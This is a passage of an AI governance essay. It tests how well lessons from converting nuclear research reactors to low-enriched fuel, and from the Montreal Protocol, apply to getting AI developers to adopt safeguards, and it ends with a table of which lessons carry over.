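Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up their references. The review left out works that mention the analogy without studying a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations. The remaining works cover four problem areas:

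- the early development of a transformative technology, including physicists' attempts to keep nuclear fission research secret before 1945
- international security, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, often with the IAEA as the model
- domestic safety regulation, including liability and the reporting of accidents

Critics reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments do not agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful because it gives researchers concepts for describing a race, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

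This defence works less well for reactor conversion, because the point of studying conversion is to predict what AI developers will do. If reactor operators respond to a subsidy and AI developers don't, the comparison has failed at its main task. But conversion partly avoids a problem Hatz notes with nuclear history, that it happened only once. Dozens of operators in many countries faced much the same decision about their fuel and made different choices.

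The closest published work is a blog post, *Governability-By-Design* (C.K., 2025). C.K. argues that nuclear technology was unusually easy to govern because power stations and weapons need very different levels of enrichment. C.K. suggests steering new technologies towards similar features, but does not discuss how to persuade an operator to change fuel. Among the works Hatz reviewed, the closest is Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology requires a lot of trust, because each side may reveal secrets.

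### AI is commercial and has many uses

Governments fund most research reactors, so they can compensate an operator for lost performance out of the same budget. Companies, by contrast, build most AI systems. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

The best argument that the reactor case carries over to AI is that commercial firms converted too. The European makers of medical isotopes competed to sell to hospitals, but they still gave up HEU. However, they had far less at stake than leading AI developers do. A government could cover much of the tens of millions of dollars each company reportedly spent on conversion, but it could hardly compensate a leading AI developer for losing its place in the market.

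The AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. That is a good argument against treating all AI like bomb material, but conversion did not treat reactors that way. It changed the fuel and let operators continue their work. A safeguard against one kind of misuse could likewise leave most uses of an AI system unaffected.

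Beneficial and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI, however. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Nearly all of a reactor's users lost a little flux when the fuel changed, whereas an AI safeguard may leave most users unaffected and greatly hinder a few specialists.

### Models can be copied

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which examines how governments could regulate AI through its chips, concedes that releasing a model's parameters has no obvious nuclear parallel. It explains that knowing how a weapon is designed has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material and the expertise. A released AI model is closer to the finished product. Running it takes much less computing than training it did, so someone with moderate skill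 can skip training, the most expensive step.

This makes partial success less valuable for AI than for reactors. Each reactor that converts leaves thieves one fewer place to steal HEU from, even if other reactors don't convert. But if nine out of ten AI developers hold back a dangerous model and the tenth publishes a similar one, anyone with suitable computers can run it.

The best reply to this objection is that safeguards can be copied too. A manufacturer has to produce every LEU fuel assembly, and each reactor needs its own safety case, but once an AI developer publishes a better training method, every other developer can use it at little cost. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House security official,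 who wants an AI equivalent that "you would want your competitors to use".

Because a safeguard is easy to copy, it should spread quickly among developers who want it. But easy copying won't get unwilling developers to adopt it, so the objection still applies to open-weight models.

### Fuel had very few suppliers

According to AI Frontiers, AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they can withhold enriched uranium. Chips come closest, because TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms may reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

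The uranium supply had some of these weaknesses too. The operators of FRM II and the Grenoble reactor bought Russian HEU when American HEU came with conditions. Measured by number of companies, the supply of advanced chips is at least as concentrated as that of research reactor fuel, which has two main manufacturers.

A more important difference is that most reactors regularly need new fuel, whereas a chip keeps working for years after its sale. Chip suppliers therefore mainly have influence over developers that want to expand. All the leading developers currently do, so this influence is considerable while the race lasts. Chips are also harder for customs officers to detect, because they are not radioactive.

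### Enrichment is one number

A reactor conversion programme can state its goal as a uranium enrichment percentage. Hatz notes in *Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace*, a co-written series, that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. This makes it hard to offer developers the benefits of AI in exchange for giving up its dangerous uses, because nobody can say exactly which uses those are.

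RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* offers a partial answer from historians. It points out that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes over where peaceful use ended and dangerous use began. Governments negotiated the thresholds, choosing ones they could agree on over the most foolproof ones. The 20% line supports this, since specialists still disagree about whether fuel just below it is safe.

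But negotiation explains only why the line is at 20% enrichment. Once governments had chosen that figure, any competent laboratory could measure whether a sample was above or below it. AI developers could agree on a definition of a dangerous model and still disagree about whether a particular model met it. The Federation of American Scientists' March 2026 account of a workshop on AI and nuclear risk reports that participants thought the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons were comparatively well understood, while those of AI were uncertain and changing (FAS, 2026).

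Hatz's series proposes "if-then commitments" instead of a fixed limit. Development continues unless a test finds a dangerous ability that the parties named in advance, in which case the agreed restrictions apply. This is a sensible substitute for an enrichment limit, provided the developer can't later drop the commitment, as Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training.

### A reactor converts once, and slowly

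After converting a reactor, an operator seldom has to make the decision again. AI developers replace their models every few months and have to decide each time which safeguards to apply. A commitment would therefore have to cover all of a developer's future models, and someone would have to keep checking that the safeguards still worked.

AI development also moves much faster than reactor conversion. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months and the fastest construction of a leading data centre at about four months. A single irradiation experiment on reactor fuel takes two to four years, long enough for a country to gain or lose a seven-month lead three to seven times.

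Some of the delay in converting reactors came from physical constraints that don't apply to AI, such as waiting for irradiated fuel to cool. Researchers can test a new AI safeguard within days or weeks, and Anthropic took about a year to greatly reduce the compute its classifiers need.

But the reply covers only the engineering. China's small research reactors needed no difficult new fuel, yet the first conversion still took more than a decade. Belgium's isotope producer took 13 years from start to finish. Governments and companies spent much of this time on negotiation, licensing and funding, and there is little reason to expect AI developers to settle these much faster.

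### Where the two cases are closer than critics allow

A reactor that converts loses roughly the same flux whether or not others convert, but some operators still cared what others did. According to a former American official, South Africa's nuclear corporation would not have cooperated until it knew that a similar reactor at Petten in the Netherlands was converting. In 1995 Paul Leventhal and Alan Kuperman, who were campaigning for conversion, told a conference that operators had accepted losses because the programme applied to everybody, so none would be at a competitive disadvantage to a rival that kept HEU.

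Both men wanted the programme to stay strict, so they had a reason to stress this point. Still, the South African case suggests that some operators were willing to convert if they were confident their rivals would too. The evidence for reassuring AI developers that their rivals will also adopt safer configurations is therefore stronger than the flux figures alone would suggest.

Operators and foreign governments also watched what the United States did at home. From about 1983 to 1995, while asking others to convert, the Department of Energy was planning a large new HEU-fuelled reactor, the Advanced Neutron Source. It abandoned the project mainly because of cost. The Soviet Union had been similarly suspicious of the 1946 Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude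 that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Anthropic faces much the same charge when it calls for a slowdown while leading the race.

It is harder to show that a sponsor persuades anyone by following its own rule, and the State Department expected this to have little effect. The safer conclusion is that a sponsor that breaks its own rule gives holdouts an excuse.

Prestige matters in both fields. Some Russian institutes valued an HEU reactor for its status even after it had shut down. Hatz cites work on the space race suggesting that prestige could also drive competition in AI between the United States and China. A subsidy that covers lost performance does not satisfy an operator or government that wants the status of having the most powerful machine.

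The National Academies attributed slow conversion in Russia partly to resistance from reactor operators and users, and added that the problem was "not confined to Russia". They found that researchers and the sponsors of conversion often had conflicting goals. They paired their proposals for reducing HEU use with a call for a 50-year American strategy for neutron research, which would have given scientists a reason to cooperate. Similarly, AI customers might more readily accept a safeguard that removes some abilities if the product is better in other ways.

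### What the ozone treaty adds

Several writers on AI prefer a different precedent, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out nearly all use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international AI developer, cites the treaty as a case in which the world replaced a harmful technology with a safer one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to scientific agreement about the danger, identifiable substitutes, and financial help and technology transfer for developing countries.

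The treaty had an advantage over reactor conversion because companies that stopped selling the old product could sell its replacement. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* describes how chemical companies developed and marketed the substitutes themselves. A reactor operator had nothing new to sell after converting. AI developers would probably accept restrictions more easily if they could make money from the safer system, but so far the main developer of Scientist AI is a nonprofit.

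The treaty also had its own arrangements for financial help, whereas reactor conversion has relied heavily on one country's annual budget. The American proposal in 2025 to stop converting domestic high-performance reactors shows how that country's decisions could end part of the work.

Governments have amended the Montreal Protocol nine times to add substances and change deadlines. They now restrict hydrofluorocarbons, which were introduced as a safer substitute. Repeated revision is a better model for AI than a single conversion, because a safeguard that works on today's models may be inadequate for the next ones.

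Most consumers gave up very little under the ozone treaty, because a refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold. The treaty therefore offers no evidence that people would accept an AI system that can't act on its own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also acknowledges that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of developer and has more immediate effects on competition.

Neither precedent shows how to decide when a limit on AI development should end, because nobody expects reactors to return to HEU or refrigerators to the old coolants. Countries might give up large benefits by limiting AI development, so they would want to know when the limit would end. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Finke recommends that the limit initially last for a fixed period, during which a new organization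 would work out when development could safely resume.

### Which lessons carry over

The table sorts the main lessons of reactor conversion by how well they withstand these objections.

| Lesson from reactors | Does it apply to AI? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the loss of performance before asking for adoption | Yes | Research has already made some AI safeguards much cheaper |
| Give little weight to promises to adopt a safeguard once it is ready | Yes | Such promises cost almost nothing in either field |
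| Measure the danger removed, not the number of adopters | Yes | One release can outweigh many careful developers |
| Assure adopters that their rivals will bear the same loss | Yes | AI developers compete much harder than reactor operators |
| Set a deadline and cut off supplies after it | On conditions | A proven alternative must exist, and no other supplier may fill the gap |
| Pay for the change | On conditions | The loss must be small enough to cover, and the funding must last |
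| Use one threshold for everybody | On conditions | Developers need a test they all trust, and regular revisions |
| Take back the dangerous material | No | The developer may keep a copy |
| Start with the willing and leave holdouts until later | Not for open-weight models | A holdout can undo the others' restraint |
| Treat a completed conversion as permanent | No | The next model needs a new decision |

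Starting with willing operators had drawbacks even for reactors. In its early years the American programme worked mainly with cooperative operators in Japan and Western Europe. Their conversions showed other operators that LEU worked, but they removed little material from the countries that most worried the US government, and the programme struggled to justify its budget. Willing AI developers could do the same by running a safeguard on a leading model and publishing what they gave up. This would reduce the danger from open-weight models only if the holdouts adopted the safeguard before releasing a comparable system.

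The lesson about payment is the hardest to apply to AI. Payment worked for American university reactors, and an AI developer might accept money for a safeguard that adds a few percent to its computing bill. But if a measure could make the developer lose its lead, an assurance that its rivals face the same limit would probably be worth more to it than any subsidy a government is likely to offer.
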